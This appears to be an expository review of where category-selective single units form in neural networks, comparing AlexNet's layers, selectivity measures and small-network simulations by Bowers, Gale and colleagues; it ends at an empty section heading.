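# Where single-unit codes for categories appear in deep networks: the lower, middle and penultimate layers compared

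## The question, the layers and the measures of selectivity

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below into a single number, called its activation, and passes it to the layer above. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layer receives the pixels and the last layer gives a score for each category. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what the layers in between do with a picture. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of connection strengths until the right category tends to get the highest score.

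Researchers sometimes find a unit in a trained network that is active for pictures of one category and little else. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in a brain a "grandmother cell", after an imagined neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Whether artificial units behave like this is an old question that is still open, and *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data, calls it fundamental to both neuroscience and AI. The narrower question here is at what depth such units form, if they form at all. Most classifiers learn from targets that give each category its own output, so a related question is whether this encourages category units in the layer just below the output or makes them unnecessary.

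Published answers disagree partly because studies have used different networks, but also because they have measured selectivity differently. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several common measures of selectivity to the same units and got sharply different results. A claim about depth is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure it is based on.

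### Units, layers and targets in AlexNet

AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is a convenient example because many studies of single units have used it. It is also tiny by present standards, so a researcher can record every unit's activation for every training image. The ImageNet training set holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as monarch butterflies and school buses.

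The network has seven hidden layers and an output layer, all with adjustable connections. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) gives the sizes of the hidden layers.

| Layer | Type | Units | Activations per unit and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | convolutional | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| conv2 | convolutional | 256 | 27 × 27 |
| conv3 | convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 |
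| conv4 | convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | convolutional | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 | 1 |
| fc7 | fully connected | 4,096 | 1 |
| fc8 | output | 1,000 | 1 |

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each conv1 filter covers 11 × 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time, applying the same weights at every position, so one filter produces a map of activations. That map is a channel, and a channel counts as one unit. A pooling step follows conv1, conv2 and conv5 and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the later layers less sensitive to exactly where something is in the picture. The units in the fully connected layers each produce one number per image instead of a map. Every unit in fc6 takes input from all the pooled conv5 values, and every unit in fc7 takes input from all of fc6.

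A unit in any layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum $z$ through an activation function. AlexNet's hidden layers use the rectified linear function, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many smaller networks use the sigmoid, which maps $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. A ReLU unit's output is never negative and often exactly zero, and both facts affect the measures below.

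The output layer, fc8, does not rectify its sums. The softmax function exponentiates its 1,000 scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which turns the scores into probabilities. Training compares these with a one-hot target, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 in the place of the correct category and 0 everywhere else. One could instead train a network on distributed targets, where each category is a pattern over many outputs, such as 110100 for one category and 011001 for another, and each output takes part in several categories. Few practical classifiers do this, but it is the natural comparison for finding out how one-hot targets affect the layer below, which in AlexNet is fc7, the penultimate layer.

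### Local and distributed codes

The terms "local" and "distributed" come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter in the founding volumes of connectionist psychology. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity, while a distributed one represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements, each of which takes part in representing many entities. AlexNet's fc8 layer is local by design, with one unit per category. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) use one-hot encoding as their example of a fully interpretable local code, and do not expect inner layers to match it.

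A code is local or distributed only with respect to some chosen set of things. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), illustrate this with an early model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words, since a word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words. Similarly, a conv5 channel in AlexNet that responds only to wheels might be a local code for wheels but not for buses. In comparing layers, this report uses "categories" to mean the ones the network learned to name, unless otherwise stated.

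Plaut and McClelland also doubt that activity alone can settle what a unit represents. A unit that stands for the word "blue" in the reading model becomes partly active for "blur", so a local code can look distributed. A distributed code can also look local, because a neuron that responds to one face out of 27 might have responded to a hundred others that were not shown. This second problem is smaller in artificial networks, where an experimenter can present the entire training set, but it does not disappear. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, leave it to experimenters and reviewers to decide what set of inputs is a reasonable test.

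Their own strict definition of a local code requires that a unit's activations for one category not overlap at all with its activations for everything else. Usually the category's activations are the higher ones. But a network, unlike a brain, uses no extra energy when its units are more active, and Gale and Bowers's group also found units with the order reversed, where the category gives the lowest activations. These selectively off units signal the category just as reliably.

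Local codes should not be expected in every layer. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* points out that a network with more independent concepts to represent than units cannot give each concept its own unit, so units end up being shared. With 256 channels, conv5 cannot provide a separate channel for each of 1,000 categories. Fc7 has 4,096 units, enough for four per category, though it may also have to encode things other than categories.

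### Three places to look

AlexNet's layers can reasonably be divided into low (conv1 and conv2), middle (conv3 to fc6) and penultimate (fc7), although there is no official border between low and middle.

Low layers are unlikely to contain single-unit codes for categories. A conv1 filter covers a patch eleven pixels wide, which is too small to show a butterfly. Zhou and colleagues estimated that the region that actually drives a unit is about 18 pixels across after the first layer and about 70 after the fifth. A local code also needs an invariant feature, something that all members of the category share and that the unit can detect from its inputs. Raw pixels offer hardly any such features. Two photographs of Monarchs, one on a leaf and one on somebody's hand, may not match in a single pixel. Low units can be selective for a colour or a slanted edge, but these appear in every category.

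Middle layers work on features that earlier layers have already extracted. Somewhere between conv3 and fc6, a unit may need only a handful of inputs to detect a combination such as orange panels between black veins, and its response could then indicate the category before the later layers. The middle layers could equally well represent parts and textures that many categories share, which later layers would then combine.

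There are intuitive reasons both to expect and to doubt single-unit codes in the penultimate layer. The fc8 score for Monarchs is a weighted sum of 4,096 activations from fc7, and the simplest set of weights would rely on one fc7 unit that is active only for Monarchs. If training tended towards such weights, fc7 would take on the one-hot form of the target and become a rough copy of fc8. It is natural to suspect this because fc7 is the hidden layer nearest to the error signal, which is already sorted by category.

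The opposite intuition is that fc8 can separate the categories itself, so fc7 doesn't have to. Suppose two penultimate units each have activation 0 or 1, and four categories are coded as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each unit is on for two categories and off for the other two, so neither is a local code. Yet if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activations, $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ equals 1 for category 11 and 0 or less for the rest. Similarly, $h_1 - h_2$ picks out 10, $h_2 - h_1$ picks out 01, and $1 - h_1 - h_2$ picks out 00. Four output units with these weights and biases recover a one-hot answer from a fully distributed code. One-hot targets therefore do not require local codes in the layer below, although training may still produce them.

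Gale and colleagues gave most of their simulated networks distributed targets because they were concerned that one-hot outputs would artificially induce local codes. Their results led them to predict local codes in the middle and higher layers, but not in the early or penultimate ones.

### Measures of selectivity, tried on one invented unit

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, ten from each of ten categories, and a ReLU unit seems to favour Monarch butterflies. Its activations for the ten Monarch photographs are 10, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 3, 0 and 0. Of the other ninety photographs, one gives 9, nine give 4, and eighty give 0. Is this a Monarch unit?

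By the strict standard it is not. Write $A$ for the activations of the category's members and $\neg A$ for all the others. The unit is a local code if

$$\min(A) > \max(\neg A) \quad \text{(selectively on)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max(A) < \min(\neg A) \quad \text{(selectively off)}.$$

Here the lowest Monarch image is at 0 and the highest image from any other category is at 9, so the two sets overlap almost completely. The test is demanding, and a unit is very unlikely to pass it by luck. If activations put 100 images in random order, the ten images of a given category would take the top ten places about once in 17 trillion tries.

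Precision gives a much friendlier answer. Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, showed paid raters the parts of those images that drove it, and asked them to name a common theme and mark the images that did not fit. Precision is the share that fits, and units above 75% counted as having a clear theme. Gale and colleagues replaced the raters with ImageNet's labels and took the largest share that any one category had among the 60:

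$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{members of the category among the 60 most activating images}}{60}.$$

Sixty images would be more than half of the invented test set, so this example uses the top five instead. Their activations are 10, 9, 8, 8 and 7. Four of the five are Monarchs, which gives a precision of 0.80, so the unit passes.

What precision leaves out is everything below the top. An ImageNet category has around 1,300 training images, so even a perfect 60 out of 60 covers less than a twentieth of it, and a unit that responds only to Monarchs on purple flowers could get full marks as a Monarch detector. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this weakness into a test. They took units with a well-matched label, doubled the number of images carrying the label by adding random ones, and checked whether each measure's score fell, as it should. Scoring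 only the most activating inputs failed for every unit: the score never dropped. (They call this measure "recall" and use "precision" for what is here recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity and not the reverse.)

The class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, looks at all the images but only through their averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from indices that neuroscientists use. With $\mu_{\max}$ for the mean activation of the category that activates the unit most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ for the mean over all other categories,

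$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

For a convolutional channel, Morcos and colleagues first average the activations over the map. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when every category has the same mean, to 1, when only one category activates the unit. The invented unit has a mean of 5 for Monarchs and 0.5 for the rest, so it scores 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. This high score hides the fact that two of the ten Monarchs left the unit at zero. A unit that responded to a single Monarch and to nothing else would score 1. Morcos and colleagues note a different limitation, that a unit carrying a little information about every category would get a low score.

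Recall at perfect precision is the graded version of the local-code test. One finds the highest activation that any non-member produces and counts the members above it:

$$\text{recall at perfect precision} = \frac{\text{members with activation above } \max(\neg A)}{\text{all members}}.$$

A score of 1 means a "selectively on" local code. The invented unit scores 0.10, since only one Monarch activates it more strongly than the outsider at 9. This measure has a weakness too, because a single image can decide the score. Without that outsider, perhaps a mislabelled photograph with a Monarch in the background, the score would rise to 0.60. Gale and colleagues therefore also report recall at 95% precision, which allows for a few images from other categories.

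Maximum informedness asks how well the unit would do as a yes-or-no detector with the best possible threshold. It builds on two rates. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of members above the threshold, and specificity is the share of non-members below it. Then

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

which is the same as the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, the share of non-members above the threshold. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, interprets it as the probability that a prediction is informed and not a guess. One computes it for every category and every threshold and keeps the largest value. For the invented unit the best threshold lies just below 3, where eight of ten Monarchs and ten of ninety outsiders are above the line: 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69. A stricter threshold just below 5 would let in only one outsider but would lose two more Monarchs, for 0.59.

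At that best threshold the false-positive rate is 11%. Yet of the 18 images above the line, ten are not Monarchs, which is 56%. These are different quantities, and the gap between them widens as categories multiply. Powers writes precision at a threshold as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{hit rate} + c \times \text{false-positive rate}},$$

where $c$ is the number of non-members per member. In the invented set $c$ is 9. In a set with 1,000 equally large categories it is 999, and a unit with exactly the same two rates would have more than 99% non-members above its threshold. The point matters for reading Gale and colleagues, whose methods define the "false alarm rate" as the share of non-members above the threshold but whose figures of over 99% for AlexNet are the share of above-threshold images that come from outside the category.

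Having many categories can also make a unit look more selective than it is. A unit that responds equally to Monarchs and one other category out of 1,000, and to nothing else, has an informedness of 0.999 for Monarchs and a CCMAS of 0.998, although half the images that activate it are not Monarchs. Both scores are high because the second category is only one of the 999 that are not Monarchs. Oikarinen and colleagues' second test for this kind of error deletes half of a label's instances at random and again looks for a drop in the score. The difference between the two means, a close relative of CCMAS, dropped noticeably for only about 60% of units, short of the 90% required to pass.

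A measure that passed both tests is intersection over union, or IoU, the number of cases where unit and label are both present divided by the number where at least one is. On whole images, with the threshold just below 3, the invented unit scores 8/20, or 0.40. Bau and colleagues apply the idea to regions inside images. They use a collection of pictures in which annotators have marked colours, textures, materials, parts and objects, most of them pixel by pixel. For each channel they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture, and compare the region above the threshold, $M$, with the region that carries the label, $L$, summing over all pictures:

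$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

If the result is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for that concept. This threshold is low enough that a channel can pass when four fifths of its active area is off the concept and it misses 94% of the concept. For example, a channel whose active regions total 300 pixels, 60 of them on a concept that covers 1,000, scores 60/1,240, or 0.048. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Their count is therefore better for comparing networks than for showing that any one channel stands for its concept.

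All of these measures except the local-code test can miss units that are selectively off for a category. Suppose a unit has activation 0 for all ten Monarchs and 5 for all ninety other images. It is a perfect local code, because its activation separates Monarchs from non-Monarchs without error. Yet no Monarch appears among its most activating images, its recall at perfect precision for Monarchs is 0, its informedness for Monarchs never rises above 0, and its CCMAS is 0.06. A survey that ranks units by any of those scores would overlook it. So would the 2020 AlexNet study, which counted a unit as local only when the category's activations were the higher ones.

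## Which tasks produce single-unit codes in small networks

Some of the earliest evidence that training can produce single-unit codes that nobody built in comes from networks small enough for researchers to plot every hidden unit. Most of these networks have a single hidden layer, so researchers cannot use them to compare depths. But they can change the task while keeping the network the same, which shows what kinds of task produce single-unit codes.

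### A logic network with readable units

In 1995 the philosopher István Berkeley and four colleagues trained a network on 576 short logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The network had fourteen input units that encoded the argument, ten hidden units, and three output units that gave the argument's type and whether it was valid. After training, the researchers presented every argument again and plotted each hidden unit's activations as dots along a line. For many units, the dots formed separate bands. Berkeley reports in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* that the arguments in most bands shared identifiable features.

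Hidden unit 8 separated the three connectives most clearly. Its activation averaged 0.82 for arguments containing "not both ... and", 0.11 for "if ... then" and 0.03 for "or", with clear gaps between the three bands. By the strict test, the unit is a local code for "not both ... and" and a selectively off unit for "or". It fails the test for "if ... then" because those activations fall between the other two bands, even though they identify the connective just as well.

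Three things weaken this evidence for category units. Two of the input units already specified the connective, so unit 8 had only to combine two numbers. Unit 8 was also unusual. Unit 3, for instance, stayed near zero for 456 arguments with no identifiable feature in common, and its other two bands each required several conditions at once. Finally, the hidden units had a Gaussian activation function, which peaks at one input sum and falls off on both sides. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, a later paper on networks of this kind, notes that such functions often produce interpretable regularities, so the bands may be due as much to the type of unit as to the task.

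### Holding several words at once

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at Bristol used the same kind of plot to test an idea about short-term memory. Suppose four units code four words, with two units active for each: 1100 for "cat", 0011 for "dog", 1010 for "sun" and 0101 for "map". If a network has to hold "cat" and "dog" at once in these units, their codes add up to 1111. But "sun" and "map" also add up to 1111, so the two pairs are indistinguishable. This is the superposition catastrophe, which the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described in 1986. A local code, with one unit per word, avoids it with the same four units, because "cat" and "dog" give 1100 and no other pair does.

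(The word "superposition" now more often refers to a network representing more features than it has units. The two problems meet in recurrent networks, where, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the hidden state may have to preserve both what arrived and how long ago.)

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues asked whether training would produce the local solution. Martin's thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), describes the set-up in detail. The network received a list of one, three, five or seven three-letter words, one word per step. Its 200 hidden units were recurrent, meaning their activations fed back into the hidden layer at the next step. After the last word, the network had to switch on the output unit for each word in the list.

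To score a unit, the researchers took its lowest activation for any member of a class and subtracted its highest activation for any non-member. Any unit that scores above zero is a local code by the strict test, but they required a score of 0.5, half the range of a sigmoid unit.

With a vocabulary of 30 words, the networks that faced the most overlap (seven-word lists and overlapping input patterns) had single-unit codes for an average of 21 words. With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and letter units replaced the word units. Networks trained on single words had no letter units, those trained on lists of three had six on average, and those trained on lists of five or seven had 28. The letter units are the more surprising result because the input spread each letter over three units and the output units stood for whole words, so neither the input nor the output layer had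 a letter unit to copy.

The networks trained on single words had one-hot targets, and their hidden layer was the penultimate layer. If one-hot targets were enough to produce local codes in the layer below, these networks should have had word units. Looking back on the study, Gale and colleagues report that local codes emerged only when the network had to recall a series.

In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained a similar network to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. Each word had three letters (consonant, vowel, consonant), and each letter had its own input unit and output unit. They varied the vocabulary and whether the words came singly or in lists, then tested the network on words it had never seen.

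| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Letter units scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

Having to hold several words was therefore not enough to produce single-unit codes. With a small vocabulary, the network succeeded using distributed codes, and Bowers and colleagues think it did so by selecting the familiar words most likely to have produced a blend. That would explain why it failed on new words. With 300 words, too many lists could produce the same blend for this method to work, and letter units appeared in all five repetitions of the experiment, averaging about 12 per network.

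The network with letter units had also trained for much longer, 15 million trials compared with one million for the single-word network. To check whether difficulty alone could produce local codes, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer from 200 units to 100, 50, 25 and finally 10. No unit scored above 0.5. But only the ten-unit network trained for a comparable time, 10 million trials, and it had too few units to give each of the 30 letters a separate one. The control therefore makes the difficulty explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

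The researchers also removed selective units one at a time. Removing a unit that was selectively on for a letter made the network fail, on average, on about 25% of the words containing that letter and almost none of the others, but the effect varied widely. Without one of its two units for "i", the network failed on every word with an "i", yet removing its only unit for "x", which had a selectivity of 0.86, did no harm. Two of the four selectively off units had the reverse effect, and removing either one made the network fail on nearly all the words that *lacked* its letter. Bowers and colleagues concluded that these were "anything-but" units, part of a distributed code for the remaining letters. Martin takes the partial losses as a sign that the selectively on units also belonged to distributed codes.

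Martin also tried and failed to replicate the 2014 experiment. None of his networks had units as selective as those in the original, longer lists did not increase selectivity, and the larger vocabulary reduced it. The replication was not exact, because he changed several training settings that had worked poorly in his software. But the original networks had recalled only about 20% of the seven-word lists from the large vocabulary, so some of the most striking letter units came from networks that mostly failed at their task. One possible cause he found is that the original study used large starting weights, which give networks more selective units before any training.

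Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the catastrophe forces a network to use local codes. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) shows that a network can store many random distributed patterns as a sum and still recover them, up to a capacity of about half a bit per unit. The blend in the four-unit example is ambiguous because there are so few units, but with 200 units, ambiguity depends on how much the network has to hold. The recurrent simulations support, at most, the claim that local codes are one solution when a network has to hold a lot in memory. Because the replication failed, it is unclear how reliably training finds that solution.

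### One item at a time

Image classifiers process one photograph at a time, so the catastrophe does not arise in this form, but researchers have reported selective units in them too. Older results for networks that process single items are mixed. Berkeley's logic network had interpretable units. But Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network to map 20 written words to arbitrary meanings and found that removing one hidden unit usually caused a few more errors on several words, as expected of a distributed code.

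Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, looked for the conditions under which networks learn single-unit codes. In an arbitrary mapping, similar inputs may need very different outputs, as with faces and names. Giving similar inputs very different internal patterns would help a network learn such a mapping, and single-unit codes are an extreme way of doing that. All three simulations used networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and distributed targets, in which a random half of the 50 output units were on.

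The first simulation paired each random binary input with one random target. Vankov and Bowers varied the share of active input units from 20% to 80%, the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, and the size of the hidden layer. They ran each of the 36 combinations ten times and found no local codes, even after lowering the required score from 0.5 to 0.3.

In the second, they made 50 artificial categories, each with ten input patterns that shared a target. The patterns within a category were either similar or dissimilar (an average cosine similarity of 0.8 or 0.2), and so were the prototypes of different categories. Again, no unit reached 0.3.

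The third simulation used 400 grey-scale photographs of faces, ten for each of 40 people, at 45 × 37 pixels. (The paper's discussion section mentions "20 people", which must be a slip, because the method and a figure caption both give 40, and that matches the total of 400.) The 500 hidden units contained no local codes when every photograph had its own target, but the network learned an average of six person-specific codes when all ten photographs of a person shared a target. It also learned the shared-target version faster, in about 23,000 trials compared with 130,000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty causes units to develop local codes.

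*Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) shows 16 such units in one network, probably because the figure marks every unit above 0.3. By Martin's count, they cover only ten of the 40 people, with four units for one person. The network learned the task for all 40, so it must have used distributed codes for most people's identities.

Vankov and Bowers say they have no good intuition about why single-unit codes emerged for photographs and not for artificial categories. The two simulations differ in several ways, including continuous versus binary inputs and natural versus random structure. Martin suspects that the measure obscured part of the reason, because it registers nothing until a category separates completely from all the rest. Using maximum informedness on similar artificial data, he found that selectivity rose as the gap between within-category and between-category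 similarity widened. Continuous inputs raised it only slightly. This suggests that what members of a category have in common matters more than whether the inputs are continuous, but it does not explain why even the favourable artificial categories fell short of 0.3 in the original study.

### What counts as one thing

Calling a unit "person-specific" assumes that a person is the right thing for it to stand for. Plaut and McClelland think that deciding what each unit should stand for is the deepest problem for local codes. A grandmother is a single, familiar individual, but most things people recognise are not. Nobody has seen this morning's piece of toast before, so a unit devoted to that piece could not explain how anyone recognises it. A unit for toast in general could, but it would not distinguish white from brown or buttered from plain, and some distinction it misses will always matter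 in some situation. The remaining option is to have a unit for every past piece of toast, with many of them responding together to a new one, but Plaut and McClelland point out that this is no longer a local code for toast. They argue that distributed codes avoid the difficulty because the patterns for two things can overlap as much as the things resemble each other.

Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, replies that the theory was only ever about familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. McClelland needs a unit for one particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and units lower in the visual system can encode the details of how this one looks. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices*, also leaves the choice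 of entity to the modeller, but requires every familiar example of the chosen type to have at least one unit that responds to it more than to anything else. That unit may respond more weakly to similar things.

The reply works as a definition, but it means that one must decide what to look for before discovering what a unit stands for. This is a minor problem in simulations, because the experimenter knows which inputs training treated as equivalent. In the face network, the photographs were identical in both conditions, but person units appeared only when the targets grouped them by person. Page's definition also requires complete coverage, so a network with units for only ten of 40 people contains some local codes but is not a localist model of those people.

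### One hidden layer is every layer at once

In a network with one hidden layer, that layer is both the lowest and the penultimate, because it receives the raw input and feeds directly into the output. If person units appear there, they might arise from the nearby targets or from features the units can detect directly in the pixels, and it is impossible to tell which from measurements on this network. If no person units appear, that is not evidence against finding them in middle layers, because middle layers do not work on raw input.

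Recurrent networks are only a partial exception. To read a seven-word list, a recurrent network applies its hidden layer seven times, so one can draw it as a stack of seven layers. But these layers all have the same weights and each receives a new word, so later layers hold more words but do not necessarily work on more abstract features.

The small networks provide more evidence about the effect of targets. Person units appeared between distributed pixel inputs and distributed targets, while the single-word memory networks had one-hot targets but no local codes. One-hot targets are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for local codes. None of these experiments changed only the form of the target, so they do not show whether one-hot targets encourage or suppress local codes. Separating the effect of the target from that of depth would also require networks with more than one hidden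 layer.

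## The 2018 simulations: shared features help, one-hot outputs hinder

In 2018, Gale and colleagues published simulations that compared one-hot with distributed targets on the same inputs, which those experiments had not done. They built artificial data in which they controlled how much the members of a class had in common, trained small networks on it, and counted the local codes in the hidden layer. They based their prediction about depth on these counts. Their networks had a single hidden layer, so the prediction depends on how well that layer models one layer of a deep network.

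### Ten classes with a built-in shortcut

Each input was a string of 500 ones and zeros, divided into ten blocks of 50 bits, and belonged to one of ten classes. The first block was all ones in members of the first class, the second block was all ones in members of the second class, and so on. The other 450 bits were random. With 12 bits and three classes, for example, 1111 0100 0010 and 1111 0001 1000 would both be in the first class, and 0010 1111 0100 would be in the second. In the standard data, a third of the random bits were ones, and each class had 50 members.

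The block is an invariant feature, and a network can identify the class from it alone. No single input bit is a local code, because a bit in the first block is on for every member of the first class and also for about a third of all other inputs. A hidden unit has to combine many bits of a block before its activation separates the class from the rest.

The networks had 500 input units, one hidden layer, and either 50 or 10 output units. In the standard condition, each class had a distributed target with 25 of the 50 outputs on. In the one-hot condition, each class had its own output, one of ten. Most networks had sigmoid hidden units, but one comparison used ReLU units. All the networks trained for 45,000 passes through the data and classified every input correctly.

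Gale and colleagues counted a unit as a local code if the gap between its activations for one class and its activations for everything else was larger than 0.05. A year earlier, Vankov and Bowers had required a gap of 0.5, and they found no local codes for artificial categories even at 0.3. The 2018 paper shows two example units, one selectively on with a gap of about 0.12 and one selectively off with a gap of about 0.2, and neither would have counted in the earlier study. The lower threshold could therefore explain part of why Gale and colleagues found roughly twenty local codes per network when Vankov and Bowers had found none. Martin, who worked on the 2018 simulations and a later thesis, notes that Bowers's group had already used 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in different papers, which makes their counts hard to compare.

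Even a small gap is still very unlikely to arise by chance. But the lower threshold lets in units that separate a class without responding to it very differently. A unit with activations between 0.56 and 0.60 for one class and between 0.10 and 0.50 for the others would pass.

There is also a problem with the formula for the gap. The paper prints it as

$$\text{selectivity} = \min\big[\min(A) - \max(\neg A),\ \max(A) - \min(\neg A)\big].$$

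For a selectively on unit, the formula gives the gap. For a selectively off unit whose activations run from 0.1 to 0.2 for the class and from 0.4 to 0.9 for the rest, the gap is 0.2, but the formula gives −0.8, the distance from the lowest member to the highest non-member. It gives −1 for a completely unselective unit whose activations run from 0 to 1 for both groups. Since the paper labels its selectively off example −0.2, the mistake is probably in the printed formula rather than the counts. But the threshold is "above 0.05", so it is unclear whether the counts include selectively off units at all. In his thesis, Martin avoids this problem by using a separate formula for each kind of unit, both giving scores between 0 and 1.

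### More local codes when the block stands out

Local codes usually made up between 0 and 10% of the hidden layer. They were most numerous with 1,000 hidden units but made up the largest share of the layer with 500. Gale and colleagues think that larger layers have so much spare capacity that they don't need local codes. The best layer size for local codes also depended on the task and the type of unit. It was about 2,000 for the data with the fewest random 1s, and smaller than usual with ReLU units or with twice as many training examples. The layers of a real network differ in width as well as depth. AlexNet's fc7 has 16 times as many units as its conv5, so a difference between them in the number of local codes need not be due to depth.

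ReLU networks had slightly more local codes than sigmoid networks. Gale and colleagues suggest that this is because ReLU networks train faster, so more of their units had passed the threshold when training stopped. The comparison is also complicated because ReLU activations have no upper limit. A gap of 0.05 is a twentieth of a sigmoid unit's range but could be a tiny fraction of a ReLU unit's, and the paper mentions no rescaling.

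Fewer training examples led to more local codes. The paper suggests that a shortcut is more efficient when there are few examples to learn, or that a small class is more likely to share some irrelevant feature by chance. The test may also contribute, since a single stray input is enough to close the gap, and a larger data set is more likely to contain one. To check this, one could train a network on 1,000 inputs and measure the gaps on random halves of them.

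Gale and colleagues found more local codes when the random part of the input contained fewer ones, and far more at the lowest density they tried. The figures below are not in the paper but follow from how it constructs the data. The second and third columns give the number of ones that inputs from other classes have in a given class's block, where that class's own inputs have 50. The last two columns give the average similarity between two inputs, defined as the number of ones they share divided by the number of ones in each.

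| Random bits that are ones | Ones in the block, average non-member | Ones in the block, highest of 450 non-members | Similarity within a class | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 | 6 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 2 in 9 | 11 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 3 in 9 (standard) | 17 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

At the lowest density, the block is easy to detect. Gale and colleagues point out that any two inputs from the same class then differ in fewer bits than any two inputs from different classes, which is not true at the other two densities.

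The effect of shared features doesn't depend on the strict test. In Martin's experiment on similar artificial data, the average maximum informedness was 0.81 when similarity was about 0.85 within classes and 0.5 between them, and 0.58 when both were about 0.5. All his networks had one-hot targets, so shared features increase selectivity under those targets too. But he didn't train networks with distributed targets on the same data, so his experiment can't show whether one-hot targets reduce selectivity.

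### Why local codes disappear near 40%

In real data, members of a class rarely share a feature without exception. To imitate this, Gale and colleagues turned some of the ones in the block into zeros, choosing different ones for each member. The number of local codes fell quickly. With $P$ for the share of the block they changed, the curves they fitted were

$$20.6 - 30.7\sqrt{P} \quad \text{(500 hidden units)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 19.7 - 32.3\sqrt{P} \quad \text{(1,000 hidden units)}.$$

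Both start with about 20 local codes and have lost about half of them by $P = 0.1$. They reach zero at 45% and 37% respectively, and the paper reports that local codes vanish at about 40%. At 40%, the block still contains 60% ones, compared with 33% elsewhere. Gale and colleagues conclude that a network then has no "drive" to learn local codes.

Another possibility is that the units still respond to the class but no longer pass the strict test. The paper does not examine this, but its data allow a rough calculation. A unit that adds up only the 50 bits of one block would give 50 for every member of the class. The 450 other inputs would give about 17 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 and a maximum of around 26. When 40% of the block is missing, members give 30, and the chance that any of the 450 others reaches 30 is only about 2%. A perfect local code is therefore still possible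 at the point where the networks stopped learning local codes.

Trained units are unlikely to have such regular weights. Suppose the unit also has small random weights, some positive and some negative, on the 450 bits outside the block, typically 0.3 times as large as the weights inside it. These add noise with a standard deviation of about 3 to the members' sums and increase the spread of the non-members' sums to about 4.4. With the full block, the lowest member is at about 43 and the highest non-member at about 30, so the unit is still a local code. With 40% of the block missing, the lowest member drops to about 23, so the unit is no longer a local code and would add nothing to the paper's count. But a threshold near 24 would still correctly classify 97% of the members and wrongly include only 4% of the non-members, for a maximum informedness of about 0.93.

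The strict test could thus hide much selectivity, but it is probably not the whole explanation. With the full block, the average similarity is 0.50 within a class and 0.39 between classes. With 40% of the block missing, these fall to 0.38 and 0.36, so two members of a class are hardly more alike than two inputs from different classes. Martin's results suggest that even a graded measure of selectivity would fall as this difference shrinks. The early losses are also hard to explain by overlap alone if the units were clean block detectors, because with 10% of the block missing, members still have 45 ones in the block and the nearest outsider has about 26. These losses make more sense if many of the original local codes had narrow gaps, like the two in the paper's example. Measuring maximum informedness at each value of $P$ would show how much of the drop comes from the test.

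The 40% limit is also specific to this data. If only one in nine of the random bits were ones, a member with 40% of its block missing would still have 30 ones there, compared with about 12 for the nearest outsider. The limit therefore gives no reason to expect local codes in an image classifier to vanish when 40% of buses have no visible wheels. The result does support the more general point that a feature has to be reliable, and rare in other classes, before a single unit can use it to separate a class completely.

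### Dropout and duplicate codes

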